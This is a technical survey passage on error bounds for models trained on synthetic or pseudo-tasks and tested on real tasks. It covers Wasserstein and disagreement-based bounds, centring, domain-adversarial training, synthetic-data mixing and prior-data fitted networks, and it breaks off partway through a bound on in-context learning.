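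**A domain classifier** learns to tell source examples from target examples. If its error on new examples is $e$, with equal numbers from each side, researchers often report $2(1-2e)$ as the divergence. This is 0 when the classifier can only guess and 2 when it is perfect. It is a lower limit, because a better classifier might separate the data more accurately. It is also uninformative once the classifier is perfect. A network separated real photographs of big cats and bears from generated ones almost perfectly for all four image generators, so this measure could hardly rank the generators.

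### Searching for a disagreement

Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, avoid both $L$ and $W_1$. They train a second classifier $f'$ to agree with the model $f$ on source data and disagree with it on unlabelled target data. Apart from a term for sampling error, their bound is

$$R_T(f)\le R_S(f)+\left[R_T(f,f')-R_S(f,f')\right].$$

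The bound holds if the true labels disagree with $f$ no more than $f'$ does, as measured by the bracketed term. Checking this condition requires target labels, which is why the title includes "almost". Rosenfeld and Garg report that the condition held nearly every time in their tests, and that the bound was consistently non-vacuous across many benchmarks.

The idea suits tasks because the second model can use the support labels that come with each real task. Suppose the first model compares only backgrounds, each class has five support photographs, and the second model uses whichever attribute separates the support set. The two would almost always agree on pseudo-tasks but disagree on about half of the real queries, so the bound would be about 0.5, which is the first model's true error on real tasks. However, if training on the disagreement fails to find the second model, the bound can be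 far too low.

### Bounds that researchers have calculated

The first meta-learning bounds with calculated values had no domain-gap term, because the training and test tasks came from the same distribution. Farid and Majumdar (2021), in *Generalization Bounds for Meta-Learning via PAC-Bayes and Uniform Stability*, add three quantities: the average training loss, a limit on how much replacing one support example can change the loss, and

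$$\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}+\ln(2\sqrt n/\delta)}{2n}}$$

for $n$ training tasks. The KL divergence measures how far training has moved a distribution over the network's starting weights from one fixed in advance.

The bound was tested on two problems. In the first, a small disc is hidden inside a larger one in each task, and the model must use a few labelled points to predict which other points fall in the small disc. In the second, called Mini-Wiki, the model predicts which of four Wikipedia articles each sentence comes from. The loss runs from 0 to 1 but is not an error rate, and the bounds hold with 99% confidence.

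| Test | Farid and Majumdar's bound | Next-best bound | Their measured test loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points in a disc | 0.221 | 0.342 | 0.166 |
| Mini-Wiki, 1-shot | 0.500 | 0.664 | 0.392 |
| Mini-Wiki, 3-shot | 0.506 | 0.637 | 0.388 |
| Mini-Wiki, 5-shot | 0.510 | 0.634 | 0.390 |

A third bound was vacuous on the disc problem, at 1.05. Farid and Majumdar's own bound is vacuous on Omniglot, partly because the KL divergence is larger for deep networks. With 10,000 tasks, the bound's square-root term exceeds 1 once the divergence reaches about 20,000.

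Chen, Shui and Marchand (2021), in *Generalization Bounds For Meta-Learning*, describe their bound as non-vacuous for deep few-shot learning. It limits the average gap between training and test loss, and depends on how much the gradient changes between batches of data rather than on a Lipschitz constant. On 20,000 generated tasks, each to estimate the centre of a cloud of 16 points, the bound was 10 to 100 times tighter than a version based on the size of the gradient. The improvement was less clear on Omniglot, and it disappeared there when each class had only one training example.

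Later work has tightened such bounds. *More Flexible PAC-Bayesian Meta-Learning by Learning Learning Algorithms* (2024) reports a numerically tighter bound than earlier ones of its kind. *Generalization Bounds via Meta-Learned Model Representations* (2024) breaks several bounds into their terms on two-class image tasks and finds that one well-known older bound is uncompetitive because of its complexity term. Wen and colleagues found on simulated data that their fast-rate bounds came closest to the measured gap, and that both shrank with more tasks or examples. These results concern the estimation term, so they give no evidence that the domain-gap term is small.

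Breitholtz and Johansson's evaluation includes a change of distribution. In their digit task, the model predicts whether a digit is below 5. The source and target both mix ordinary handwritten digits with digits on coloured backgrounds, but in different proportions. In their X-ray task, the source combines one hospital collection with a fifth of another, and the target is the rest of the second. In both tasks, no kind of image is more than about 11 times as common in the target as in the source.

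Some bounds became informative once Breitholtz and Johansson used part of the training data to choose the reference network. The tightest of these has a term that requires target labels. The next was almost as tight and needs no target labels; it reweights source examples by the density ratio. It also multiplies its estimation term by the largest ratio, so a term that would be 0.01 without a shift becomes 0.11. Breitholtz and Johansson assumed that the ratios were known exactly, which was true by construction but would not be in practice. The guarantee covers a network drawn at random from a distribution around the trained one.

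So bounds for neural networks can be informative under a change of distribution if the source and target overlap and share a labelling rule. Pseudo-tasks and real tasks are not guaranteed to meet either condition, and none of these evaluations involved training on pseudo-tasks and testing on real ones.

### Certificates and rankings

A certificate is an upper limit on the model's error that someone could rely on before deployment. Every term, including $L$, has to be a valid upper limit, and the labelling assumption has to hold. Rosenfeld and Garg point out that some methods for estimating error under a shift are accurate on average but far too optimistic for a sizeable share of shifts, so accuracy on average is not enough for a certificate.

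To choose between pseudo-task generators, the distance only has to rank them correctly, so an error that affects them all equally does no harm. Keeping the error equal requires measuring every generator on the same fixed features and with the same number of examples. In ten dimensions, for example, a generator that matches the real data perfectly would score about 0.5 with 1,000 examples and 0.32 with 100,000. Measuring the distance between two random halves of the real data shows how much of a score comes from sampling alone.

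The best evidence for ranking comes from the optimal transport dataset distance, which correlated strongly with how much pretraining on one labelled dataset helped with another. But those datasets had human labels. A distance between unlabelled features would be zero for the generator that groups photographs by background. Even when two tasks share a labelling rule, equal distances can correspond to very different errors, as they did for the sliding disks.

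Breitholtz and Johansson also asked whether bounds could rank models. Architectures with lower bounds tended to perform better on the target, but they call this evidence inconclusive. The bounds were not useful for deciding when to stop training, because they were not lowest when target error was lowest. These comparisons provide little evidence about whether bounds can rank generators, since the source and target stayed the same throughout.

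A distance is most useful for shortlisting generators before testing them on labelled real tasks. The test needs few labels even with several candidates. With labelled queries from 600 independent real tasks, the 95% margin rises only from 0.05 for a single model to 0.07 for the best of ten.

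## Ways of making the distance smaller, and what they change

If the pseudo-tasks lie far from the real tasks, a designer can change the features, the training objective, the generator or the training data. Scaling down the features does not help, because the bound depends on the product $L\,W_1$, and the decrease in $W_1$ is offset by an increase in $L$. The other methods can reduce the domain-gap term, but most also change another part of the bound.

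### Centring each task

VISION subtracts each task's mean, computed over the support and query nodes together. Guan and colleagues write in their proof that this considerably reduces $W_1$, but they don't report measuring the reduction.

There is a guarantee of this kind for a related distance, $W_2$, whose square is the smallest average squared distance that probability mass must move. Let $P$ and $Q$ have means $m_P$ and $m_Q$, and let $\bar P$ and $\bar Q$ be the same distributions after centring. For any transport plan,

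$$\mathbb{E}\|x-x'\|^2=\|m_P-m_Q\|^2+\mathbb{E}\|(x-m_P)-(x'-m_Q)\|^2.$$

The first term on the right is the same for every plan, so choosing the cheapest plan gives

$$W_2^2(P,Q)=\|m_P-m_Q\|^2+W_2^2(\bar P,\bar Q).$$

Centring removes exactly the squared difference between the means and leaves the rest. It can never raise $W_2$.

Centring each task by subtracting its mean can also raise $W_1$. Suppose every point in one task is at 0, while another task has 90% of its points at 0 and 10% at 10. Then $W_1=0.1\times10=1$. The second task has mean 1, so centring moves its points to $-1$ and 9 and leaves the first task at 0. This raises $W_1$ to $0.9\times1+0.1\times9=1.8$, because the few distant points shift the mean, and subtracting it moves the 90% of points that already matched.

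Centring can at most double $W_1$. To see this, take the cheapest plan for the original distributions and use it for the centred ones. By the triangle inequality,

$$W_1(\bar P,\bar Q)\le\mathbb{E}\|x-x'\|+\|m_P-m_Q\|\le2\,W_1(P,Q),$$

because the distance between the means is no larger than the average distance moved. No smaller factor would always work. With 1% of the points at 100 instead of 10% at 10, $W_1$ rises from 1 to 1.98.

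Unequal class sizes can have the same effect without any distant points. Suppose a task has two classes, one at $-1$ and the other at $1$. Pseudo-tasks contain equal numbers of points from each class, but 90% of the photographs in the botanist's folder might show one species.

| Difference between the two tasks | $W_1$ before | $W_1$ after | $W_2$ before | $W_2$ after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every value shifted by 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
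| 10% of one task's points at 10, the rest at 0 | 1 | 1.8 | 3.16 | 3 |
| Classes at $-1$ and 1, split 50/50 or 10/90 | 0.8 | 0.96 | 1.26 | 0.98 |

Since $W_1$ is never larger than $W_2$, a bound with $L\,W_2$ as its domain-gap term is also valid. Centring cannot increase this term, but before centring it is at least as large as $L\,W_1$.

These results compare one task with another, so they carry over to distances that keep each task's points together, but not to distances between pooled features. In the earlier example, each pseudo-task had points at both 0 and 1, each real task had all its points at one of the two, and the pooled distance was 0. Centring moves the pseudo-task points to $-0.5$ and 0.5 and all the real-task points to 0, which raises the pooled distance to 0.5. If VISION's theorem is about pooled features, as its wording suggests, centring could increase its distance term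 from zero.

### What the mean can tell a model

Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, give an example in which shifting each domain by a constant raises the joint error $\lambda$ from 0 to 1. The source is uniform on $[-1,0]$, with label 1 above $-0.5$. The target is uniform on $[1,2]$, with label 1 below 1.5. A model that outputs 1 between $-0.5$ and 1.5 is always right, so $\lambda=0$. Adding 1 to the source inputs and subtracting 1 from the target inputs moves both domains onto $[0,1]$. The distance $W_1$ falls from 2 to 0, but the source labels are now 1 above 0.5 and the target labels are 1 below it. Any model is wrong about each point in exactly one of the domains, so $\lambda=1$.

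A meta-trained model would cope with this reversal, because the support set shows which side has which label. It can have trouble when the two kinds of task group their points differently. Suppose that pseudo-tasks group photographs by background, real tasks group them by species, and all the pseudo-task photographs are much brighter. A single model could use brightness to decide whether to group by background or species, so $\lambda=0$. Centring removes the difference in brightness, so the model has to rely on the support set, and $\lambda$ returns to its earlier value, 0.25 with one photograph per class.

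This loss would make little difference to a model trained only on pseudo-tasks. The training data would contain no dark photographs, so the model could not learn what darkness means. The loss matters more if the training data include some real tasks.

### Training features to be indistinguishable

A more flexible approach is to train the features themselves. In a domain-adversarial neural network (DANN), one part of the network is trained to tell source features from target features, and the feature extractor is trained to prevent this while keeping source error low. The usual argument for such methods is that a smaller distance means a smaller bound. But the error can rise while one term of its upper bound falls, so *Free Lunch to Meet the Gap* (2025), a paper on few-shot learning across domains, is wrong to conclude that reducing the discrepancy "in turn reduces the error of the classifier".

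Matching the feature distributions can force a model to make errors when the label proportions differ between source and target. If the features have the same distribution in both domains, so do the predictions. Suppose that half the source examples have label 1, compared with 90% of the target examples. A model that predicts label 1 for a fraction $a$ of the examples in each domain has a source error of at least $|a-0.5|$ and a target error of at least $|0.9-a|$. The two errors add up to at least 0.4, so reducing the source error below 0.4 raises the minimum possible target error.

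Zhao and colleagues prove a lower bound that also covers features that match only partly. It uses the Jensen–Shannon distance $d_{\mathrm{JS}}$, which runs from 0 to 1. Its square is the average KL divergence, in bits, of two distributions from their midpoint. If the label frequencies are further apart than the feature distributions, then

$$R_S(f)+R_T(f)\ge\tfrac12\left(d_{\mathrm{JS}}(P_S^{Y},P_T^{Y})-d_{\mathrm{JS}}(P_S^{Z},P_T^{Z})\right)^2,$$

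where $Y$ stands for the labels and $Z$ for the learned features. The proof uses the fact that predictions cannot be further apart than the features they come from. It then allows for the difference between predicted and true label frequencies, which is small if the errors are small. The result still holds if source and target each have their own feature extractor.

The bound is loose. For the label frequencies of 50% and 90%, it gives 0.07, while the direct argument gives 0.4. Zhao and colleagues point out that it gives 0 for their shifted-intervals example, where the errors add up to 1.

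It is also of little use for standard few-shot tasks. Each class usually has the same number of queries, and the class numbers are arbitrary, so label frequencies are equal in pseudo-tasks and real tasks. The lower bound is then 0, which rules out one cause of failure but not others, such as a conflict in grouping.

Zhao and colleagues trained a DANN on four source–target pairs drawn from three collections of digit images, MNIST, USPS and SVHN. Target accuracy rose quickly, in fewer than 10 iterations, then gradually fell while source accuracy kept improving. This fits the theory, because the digits have different frequencies in the three collections. They saw a similar decline on datasets they had deliberately unbalanced.

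### Information lost, or the wrong rule learned

Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019) made a related criticism at about the same time in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*. Once a network's features are fixed, the models built on them are a subset of the models the network could have used, so the divergence can only fall or stay the same, and $\lambda$ can only rise or stay the same. An algorithm that minimises source error and divergence doesn't account for any rise in $\lambda$.

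In one example, each data point has two coordinates, and its label is 1 if the second is positive. The coordinates always have opposite signs in the source domain and the same sign in the target domain. Each coordinate on its own has the same distribution in both domains and is enough to predict every source label. A network that keeps only the second coordinate has a target error of 0, compared with 1 for a network that keeps only the first. Both networks fit the source labels and match the feature distributions exactly, so the training data gives no basis for choosing between them.

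Johansson and colleagues also tested DANNs on MNIST, with all ten digits in the source and some missing from the target. Ordinary training should do well here because the source covers the target, but the DANNs got steadily worse as more digits were removed. They then froze the features and retrained the final classifier on target labels. This recovered almost all of the accuracy, so the features still contained the information needed to classify the target digits.

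This doesn't show that $\lambda$ stayed small, because a small $\lambda$ requires a single classifier that works on both domains. With Zhao and colleagues' shifted intervals, a classifier trained on target labels would also be perfect, even though $\lambda=1$.

Johansson and colleagues propose a bound that doesn't require the two distributions to match. Where source examples are common enough, it reweights their errors by the density ratio, and it adds a penalty for target examples in regions where the source is sparse. A third, unobservable term accounts for information that the features discard unequally in source and target. It is zero if the features are invertible. Centring would be invertible if the model also received the task mean, but then the difference between the means would remain.

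### Matching class by class

One response to these criticisms is to match the features separately for each class, as *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* does for classification. *COD* (2024) extends this approach to regression, where labels are continuous.

A bound in Yeom, Chae and colleagues (2026), *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions*, shows why this helps. Let $\pi_S(c)$ and $\pi_T(c)$ be the frequencies of class $c$, $R_{S,c}$ the source error on that class, and $P_{S,c}$ and $P_{T,c}$ its feature distributions. Then

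$$R_T\le R_S+\sum_c|\pi_S(c)-\pi_T(c)|\,R_{S,c}+L\sum_c\pi_T(c)\,W_1(P_{S,c},P_{T,c}).$$

The frequency term is small if the model is accurate on every class. If a class has a frequency of 50% in one set of tasks and 90% in the other, and the error on each class is 0.05, the term is 0.04. Matching the overall feature distributions here would force the errors on the pseudo-tasks and the real tasks to add up to at least 0.4.

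Matching by class is difficult because it requires target labels, or guesses at them, and classes that correspond across the two domains. VISION's pseudo-classes may have no counterpart among the real topics.

Matching by class can also discard useful features. Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts*, consider features whose distribution, given the label, must be the same in every training domain. They prove that adding domains can never increase the information that the best such features carry about the label. In their experiment with a fixed training budget, accuracy on a new domain rose and then fell as they added training domains. They instead use several expert networks, each matching features only across the domains it handles. The same problem could arise when combining many simulators if features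 useful for most kinds of table were absent from a few.

### Widening the pseudo-tasks

Another option is to leave the features alone and train on more varied tasks. Suppose the real tasks lie at distance $W$ from the pseudo-tasks, and we know the model's worst average error over all task distributions within distance $\rho<W$. Then

$$R_{\text{real}}(f)\le\sup_{P:\,W_1(P,P_{\text{pseudo}})\le\rho}R_P(f)+L\,(W-\rho).$$

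The proof mixes the two distributions, giving weight $\rho/W$ to the real tasks. The mixture is at distance exactly $\rho$ from the pseudo-tasks and $W-\rho$ from the real ones, so inequality (4) is needed only for the remaining $W-\rho$. With a pseudo-task error of 0.05, $L=2$ and $W=0.2$, the ordinary bound is 0.45. If the worst error within $\rho=0.15$ is 0.12, the new bound is $0.12+2\times0.05=0.22$. However, training then has to keep the error low on harder tasks.

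*Improving the Generalization of Meta-learning on Unseen Domains via Adversarial Shift* (2021) presents an early method of this kind. Each training step draws three labelled tasks from a single source. It uses the first to train a "shift layer", which rescales and shifts the network's features to raise the loss, with a penalty for moving them far. The layer then turns the second task into a harder pseudo-task, and the model trains on this and the unaltered third task.

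The resulting loss is not a certified worst case, because the layer can make only one kind of change. The method also gives any change of label an infinite cost, so it widens the range of features but not the range of labelling rules. It would therefore not prepare a model for tasks that group photographs differently.

Widening also has a limit. In *Generalizing to Unseen Domains with Wasserstein Distributional Robustness under Limited Source Knowledge*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2022) draw a Wasserstein ball for each class, large enough to include that class's distribution in every training domain. On VLCS, an image collection with five classes, every pair of balls overlapped. The worst case can then give two classes the same features, which no classifier could separate. Wang and colleagues therefore require the worst-case distributions of different classes to stay a minimum distance apart,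 so the guarantee covers only targets whose classes are at least that far apart.

### Combining several generators

A designer with several generators can compare the real tasks with a mixture of them. For any weights $\pi_i$ that add up to 1, Yeom and colleagues prove that

$$R_T(f)\le\sum_i\pi_i R_i(f)+L\,W_1\Big(P_T,\sum_i\pi_iP_i\Big),$$

where $R_i$ is the model's error on source $i$. This is the duality argument again, with the mixture as the source, so it needs the same assumption about labels.

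Mixing simulators can reduce the distance when some real tasks resemble one simulator's tasks and some resemble another's, but not when the real tasks fall in between. Suppose one simulator puts all its tasks at 0 and another puts them all at 10. If the real tasks are split equally between 0 and 10, each simulator alone is at distance 5 from them, but an equal mixture is at distance 0. If all the real tasks are at 5, the mixture is at distance 5, the same as either simulator alone.

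The bound holds for every choice of weights, so an extra simulator that doesn't resemble the real tasks can have weight zero. Including it in training could still use up training time or make the model worse on the relevant tasks.

Yeom and colleagues also claim that their training loss controls the distance between classes in different domains. Their inequality bounds the average $W_1$ distance by the sum of the loss, a measure of scatter and the diameter of the feature space. But $W_1$ can never exceed the diameter, and the other two terms are never negative, so the inequality holds for any features. It gives no reason to think that lowering the loss brings the domains closer.

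### Mixing in real data

Adding real tasks to the training set also reduces the distance. If a fraction $\alpha$ of the training distribution is pseudo-tasks and the rest is real, the training distribution's distance from the real-task distribution is exactly $\alpha W_1(P_{\text{pseudo}},P_{\text{real}})$. Replacing half the pseudo-tasks with real ones halves the domain-gap term but raises the estimation term if real tasks are scarce.

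The simplest bound for the trade-off is a poor guide to mixing pseudo-tasks with real ones. Suppose the domain-gap term is 0.3 for pseudo-tasks alone, the estimation term is 0.4 for the available real tasks alone, and pseudo-tasks are unlimited. If $\alpha$ is the weight on pseudo-tasks, the two terms sum to $0.3\alpha+0.4(1-\alpha)$. This is a straight line, so its minimum is always at one end, in this case $\alpha=1$, which means ignoring the real tasks. Shidani, Farghly and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Real Data* that, under the traditional analysis, the best amount of synthetic data is likewise either none or unlimited, which doesn't match experimental results.

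They analyse kernel regression, a method that predicts a number from similar examples, and treat the synthetic data as a pull towards the generator's own prediction rule. Their bound on the error is U-shaped, with its minimum when the ratio of synthetic to real examples is proportional to

$$\left(\frac{D+\sigma^2}{N D}\right)^{4r/(16r+1)}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of real examples, $\sigma^2$ is the noise in their labels, $r$ describes the kernel, and $D$ measures how far the generator's labelling rule is from the true one. The exponent is between 0.22 and 0.25, so sixteen times as much real data roughly halves the best ratio, and halving $D$ raises it by less than 20%. A second theorem, for more general models, instead uses $W_2$ between the data distributions and also predicts a U shape.

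Shidani and colleagues tested this on brain scans, with models that mark the damage caused by multiple sclerosis. They trained on 100 real scans, or about 4,500 image slices, plus between 0.25 and 8 times as many synthetic ones. Validation loss fell and then rose as they added synthetic images, whereas adding real scans always helped. This U-shaped curve became sharper when they stopped the image generator early, which left more noise in the images. The generator had trained on other real scans from the same source, so some of the benefit probably came from that extra real data.

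The formula for the best ratio gave 1.958, close to the observed value of 2, but it gave 0.12 once the data were normalised to unit variance. A change of units should not alter the best mixture, so the close match is weak evidence for the formula. The paper's practical advice, based on both experiments and theory, is to use one to two synthetic examples for each real one.

### Choosing which synthetic data to keep

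Some differences between synthetic and real data may not affect test error. *High-dimensional Analysis of Synthetic Data Selection* (Rezaei, Kovacevic and colleagues, 2025) studies linear regression with large numbers of both features and examples. Real and synthetic data share true coefficients, so their labelling does not conflict, but their means and covariances can differ. When the training set includes enough real data, the test error depends on the covariances but not the means.

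Training only on synthetic data is different. If both covariances are the identity matrix and there are $p$ features, the error is proportional to

$$p+\|\mu_{\text{real}}\|^2\sin^2\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the real and synthetic means. If the real mean has length $\sqrt p$ and the synthetic mean is at right angles to it, the error doubles. But if the synthetic mean points in the same direction and is ten times as long, it adds nothing to the error, although $W_1$ is then at least $9\sqrt p$.

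VISION also trains only on synthetic tasks, so this gives some support to centring. But subtracting the mean does not correct a difference in variance. If both means are 0 and the synthetic features have half the real variance in every direction, the error in this model doubles. VISION's training features probably vary less than the raw features it receives in testing, because they are partly averages over neighbouring nodes.

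Rezaei and colleagues prove that in some settings the best synthetic data have a covariance proportional to that of the real data. They then select generated images to match the real covariance within each class. On CIFAR-10, ImageNet-100 and RxRx1, a collection of cell images, their method performed as well as or better than recent selection methods. Estimating the covariance requires real labelled images of each class, which the designer of a pseudo-task generator may not have.

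### Minimising the bound itself

Nguyen, Nguyen-Tri and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Improving Generalization of Few-Shot Models with Synthetic Data*, build their training loss from a bound. They divide the data into $K$ regions and penalise differences between the model's outputs on real and synthetic examples in the same region. They also penalise outputs that vary a lot within a region. They report higher accuracy than earlier methods on several image datasets.

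This does not mean that the value of the bound is informative. For a loss between 0 and 1, it includes the term

$$\left(\frac1{\sqrt n}+\frac1{\sqrt g}\right)\sqrt{2K\ln2+2\ln(2/\delta)}$$

for $n$ real and $g$ synthetic examples. With five regions, 80 real examples, 2,500 synthetic ones and 95% confidence, this term alone is 0.50. With five real examples it is 1.77. Training cannot reduce it, since it doesn't depend on the model.

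A corollary for unlimited data replaces the distance between real and synthetic examples with the average distance between the model's outputs on them. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the two distributions can be far apart as long as the model treats them as similar. But the average is over random pairs, which often belong to different classes. If the real and synthetic data are identical, and a perfect classifier outputs $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ for two equally common classes, the average distance between outputs is 0.71. This distance appears twice in the corollary's simplest form, so the bound is $1.41L$ even though the model makes no mistakes. Dividing the data into regions with one class each avoids this problem.

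To get from similar outputs to similar losses, the corollary also requires the labels to agree, so that any two examples with the same output have the same loss. The model that compares only backgrounds breaks this condition.

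## Tasks simulated from a broad prior: when a large distance does little harm

On a rival account of training on simulated tasks, the average distance between simulated and real tasks hardly matters. The trained network approximates Bayesian prediction, with the simulator as its prior, and updates that prior on each support set. As long as the prior gives tasks like the real one a reasonable share of its probability, simulated tasks that look nothing like the real one do little harm, because the support set rules them out.

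### How a PFN learns Bayesian prediction

In PFN training, each task comes from a data-generating process drawn from the prior. The network outputs a probability for each possible query label, and its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true label. TabPFN was trained on about 130 million simulated datasets, according to *TabClustPFN* (2026).

This loss rewards Bayesian answers. Imagine that a million simulated tasks happened to have the same support set $D$ and the same query features $x$, and that the query had label 1 in 70% of them. The network receives the same input each time, so it minimises its average loss by giving label 1 a probability of 0.7. In general, the best output is the posterior predictive distribution,

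$$p(y\mid x,D)=\int p(y\mid x,\phi)\,p(\phi\mid x,D)\,d\phi,$$

which averages the labelling rules of all the processes $\phi$ in the prior, weighted by how probable each process is given the data. Computing this integral directly is infeasible for realistic priors. A trained PFN approximates it.

Current PFNs include TabPFN-3.5, TabICLv2, Mitra-v2 and Seldon. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) lists the ingredients of the TabPFN and TabICL priors: structural causal models (random graphs of variables that influence each other), random neural networks and, for TabICL, tree-based functions. *Amortizing Causal Sensitivity Analysis via Prior Data-Fitted Networks* (Javurek, Frauen and colleagues, 2026) aims for a prior as "broad" as possible for its setting. Such breadth can conflict with the resemblance to real tables that *Seldon TFM family* relies on.

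### Two priors for one mean

Suppose each task is to estimate an unknown mean $\mu$ from five observations with noise variance 1. In every real task, $\mu=1$. One simulator draws $\mu$ from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 10, written $N(0,10^2)$, and another from $N(0,0.1^2)$.

Two tasks with the same noise and means $\mu$ and 1 are $|\mu-1|$ apart. All the real tasks are identical, so the only transport plan moves every simulated mean to 1. For a prior with standard deviation $s$, the distance is therefore

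$$W_1=\mathbb{E}|\mu-1|=s\sqrt{\tfrac2\pi}\,e^{-1/(2s^2)}+1-2\Phi(-1/s),$$

where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. This gives $7.94+0.08$, or about 8.0, for the broad prior, and 1.0 for the narrow one.

To find the errors, assume that each network has learned exact Bayesian prediction. Its estimate is a weighted average of the prior mean, 0, and the sample mean $\bar x$, with weights proportional to their precisions, $1/s^2$ and 5. The estimate is therefore $a\bar x$, with

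$$a=\frac{5}{5+1/s^2},\qquad \mathbb{E}(a\bar x-\mu)^2=(1-a)^2\mu^2+\frac{a^2}{5}.$$

The first part of the error comes from pulling the estimate towards 0, and the second from noise in the sample. The broad prior has $a=0.998$, so at $\mu=1$ its error is $0.000004+0.199$, or about 0.20. The narrow prior has $a=0.048$ and an error of $0.907+0.0005$, or about 0.91.

| Prior for the mean | $W_1$ to the real task | Squared error on simulated tasks | Squared error on real tasks |
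|---|---|---|---|
| $N(0,0.1^2)$ | 1.0 | 0.0095 | 0.91 |
| $N(0,1^2)$ | 1.17 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| $N(0,10^2)$ | 8.0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The narrow prior has the smallest distance and the lowest error on simulated tasks, but by far the highest error on real ones. The intermediate prior has the lowest error on real tasks, and a prior that is too broad increases that error much less than one that is too narrow.

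Which prior has the lower error depends on the real mean and on the number of observations. If every real mean were 0.05, the narrow prior would have an error of 0.003, against 0.20 for the broad one. The number of observations matters because a broad prior needs data to narrow it down. With one observation and a real mean of 1, the two priors have exactly the same error, 0.98.

### Why the distance ranks the priors wrongly

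Inequality (4) still holds in this example. The ranking goes wrong because the distance leaves out $L$, which differs between the two networks. To calculate $L$, it is easier to use the absolute error. If $e$ is the average noise in the sample, the estimate misses by

$$a\bar x-\mu=-(1-a)\mu+ae.$$

Changing $\mu$ by 1 changes the error by $1-a$, so the average absolute error is Lipschitz in the task with constant $L = 1-a$. $L$ is 0.002 for the broad prior and 0.95 for the narrow one, which makes the domain-gap terms 0.016 and 0.95. Adding the errors on simulated tasks gives bounds of 0.37 and 1.03, close to the true errors of 0.36 and 0.95. With these values of $L$, the bound ranks the two priors correctly.

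But authors usually bound $L$ differently. Liu and colleagues, for example, add the largest possible change in the prediction to the largest possible change in the true answer. Here that gives $1+a$, which is 2.0 for the broad prior and 1.05 for the narrow one, and the domain-gap terms become 16 and 1.05. The ranking is wrong again, because adding the two changes ignores that they cancel. The network with the broad prior has low error because its estimate follows the true mean. Constraining its weights to make it smoother could make it behave more like the network with the narrow prior.

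A designer can test a network on simulated tasks from different parts of the prior to measure how its error varies, without using any real data. If the error is nearly constant, changing the mix of these tasks will do little harm. The error could still be higher on kinds of task that the simulator never produces.

Checking only whether the prior covers the real task does not distinguish the two priors either, because both give some probability to every interval around 1. But the broad prior produces a simulated mean between 0.9 and 1.1 about once in 126 draws, and the narrow prior about once in $10^{19}$. Among 130 million simulated datasets, the broad prior would produce about a million such tasks and the narrow prior almost certainly none.

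### Splitting the error on real tasks

Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?*, make the rival account exact. They compare a PFN with an oracle that knows each real task's labelling rule, and divide the PFN's extra log loss into five terms. Let $c$ be the share of real tasks that one could obtain by reweighting the prior. Then

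$$\text{extra loss}=\text{coverage}+c\,(\text{amortisation}+\text{context}+\text{transport})+(1-c)\,\text{off-support}.$$

- **Coverage** is the average KL divergence from the real labelling rule to the closest one in the prior.
- **Amortisation** measures how far the network is from exact Bayesian prediction on simulated tasks.
- **Context** is the loss that even exact Bayesian prediction suffers because the support set is finite.
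- **Transport** is the covariance, over simulated tasks, between a task's density ratio (how many times more common it is in reality) and the network's extra loss on it.
- **Off-support** is the network's extra loss, compared with the closest labelling rule in the prior, on real tasks that the prior gives probability zero.

Coverage compares only labelling rules, and the formula contains no distance between features. Coverage can therefore be zero even if the simulator never produces features like the real ones. The network may still do badly on the real features, but the off-support term accounts for that loss, along with any loss on tables with more rows than those in training. This term can be negative if the network generalises beyond its prior.

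The transport term explains the example with two priors. As before, the average squared error on real tasks equals the average on simulated tasks plus the covariance. Suppose that real means are spread evenly between 0.9 and 1.1, so that a density ratio exists. The covariance is $-0.0004$ for the broad prior, because the error is almost the same at every mean, and 0.90 for the narrow prior, because the real tasks fall where the error is high. The density-ratio bound of Odunlami and colleagues multiplies the broad prior's simulated error of 0.20 by the largest ratio, 126, which gives a limit of 25. The limit is this high because the bound allows for all the error falling on the tasks that are most common in reality, whereas the covariance uses the actual pattern of errors.

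Hülskamp and colleagues conclude that misplaced prior probability is "not harmful per se". Their formula is an identity, so it holds whenever its conditions are met, but applying it to real tasks requires quantities that nobody knows. They say measuring the coverage, transport and off-support terms for PFNs is still an open problem.

They did measure the amortisation term for a prior whose exact predictions they could approximate with long Monte Carlo runs. This prior took its features from TabICL's simulator and its labels from small random neural networks. A PFN trained on it came very close to the Monte Carlo predictions. The remaining gap was largest at context sizes that were rare in training.

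The match was less complete for TabICL's full prior, where they had no exact answer to compare with. They trained several copies of a small TabICLv2 on different simulated data. The estimation error shrank roughly in inverse proportion to the number of datasets, as theory predicts. Beyond about 10,000 datasets, however, the rate at which two copies predicted different classes on real tables fell only from 9.1% to 7.6%. The copies disagreed more on datasets outside the prior's support, where training does little to determine the answer. Averaging the predictions of eight full-size copies beat the average single copy on all 51 real datasets in the TabArena benchmark.

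### Finding the right family of tasks

A practical prior mixes many families of task, most of them irrelevant to any one user. Wakayama and Suzuki, in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, which they presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, calculate how much the irrelevant families cost. They study regression with squared loss. Their first result splits the error of any predictor $M$ in two:

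$$\mathbb{E}\big(M-f(x)\big)^2=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big(M-M_{\text{Bayes}}\big)^2}_{\text{Bayes gap}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{Var}\big(f(x)\mid D\big)}_{\text{posterior variance}}.$$

Here $f$ is the true function in the task and $M_{\text{Bayes}}$ is its posterior mean at the query. The cross term from expanding the square averages to zero because $f(x)-M_{\text{Bayes}}$ has mean zero given the data. More training can shrink the Bayes gap but not the posterior variance, which can shrink only with more support examples. For the two priors above, the posterior variance equals the error on simulated tasks, 0.20 for the broad prior and 0.0095 for the narrow one.

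Their second result concerns a prior with $T$ families, in which the true family has probability $q$. After $k$ examples, the posterior variance is at most the minimax risk of the true family plus

$$5B^2\left(\frac{1-q}{q}\,e^{-\Delta k/2}+(T-1)\,e^{-Ck}\right).$$

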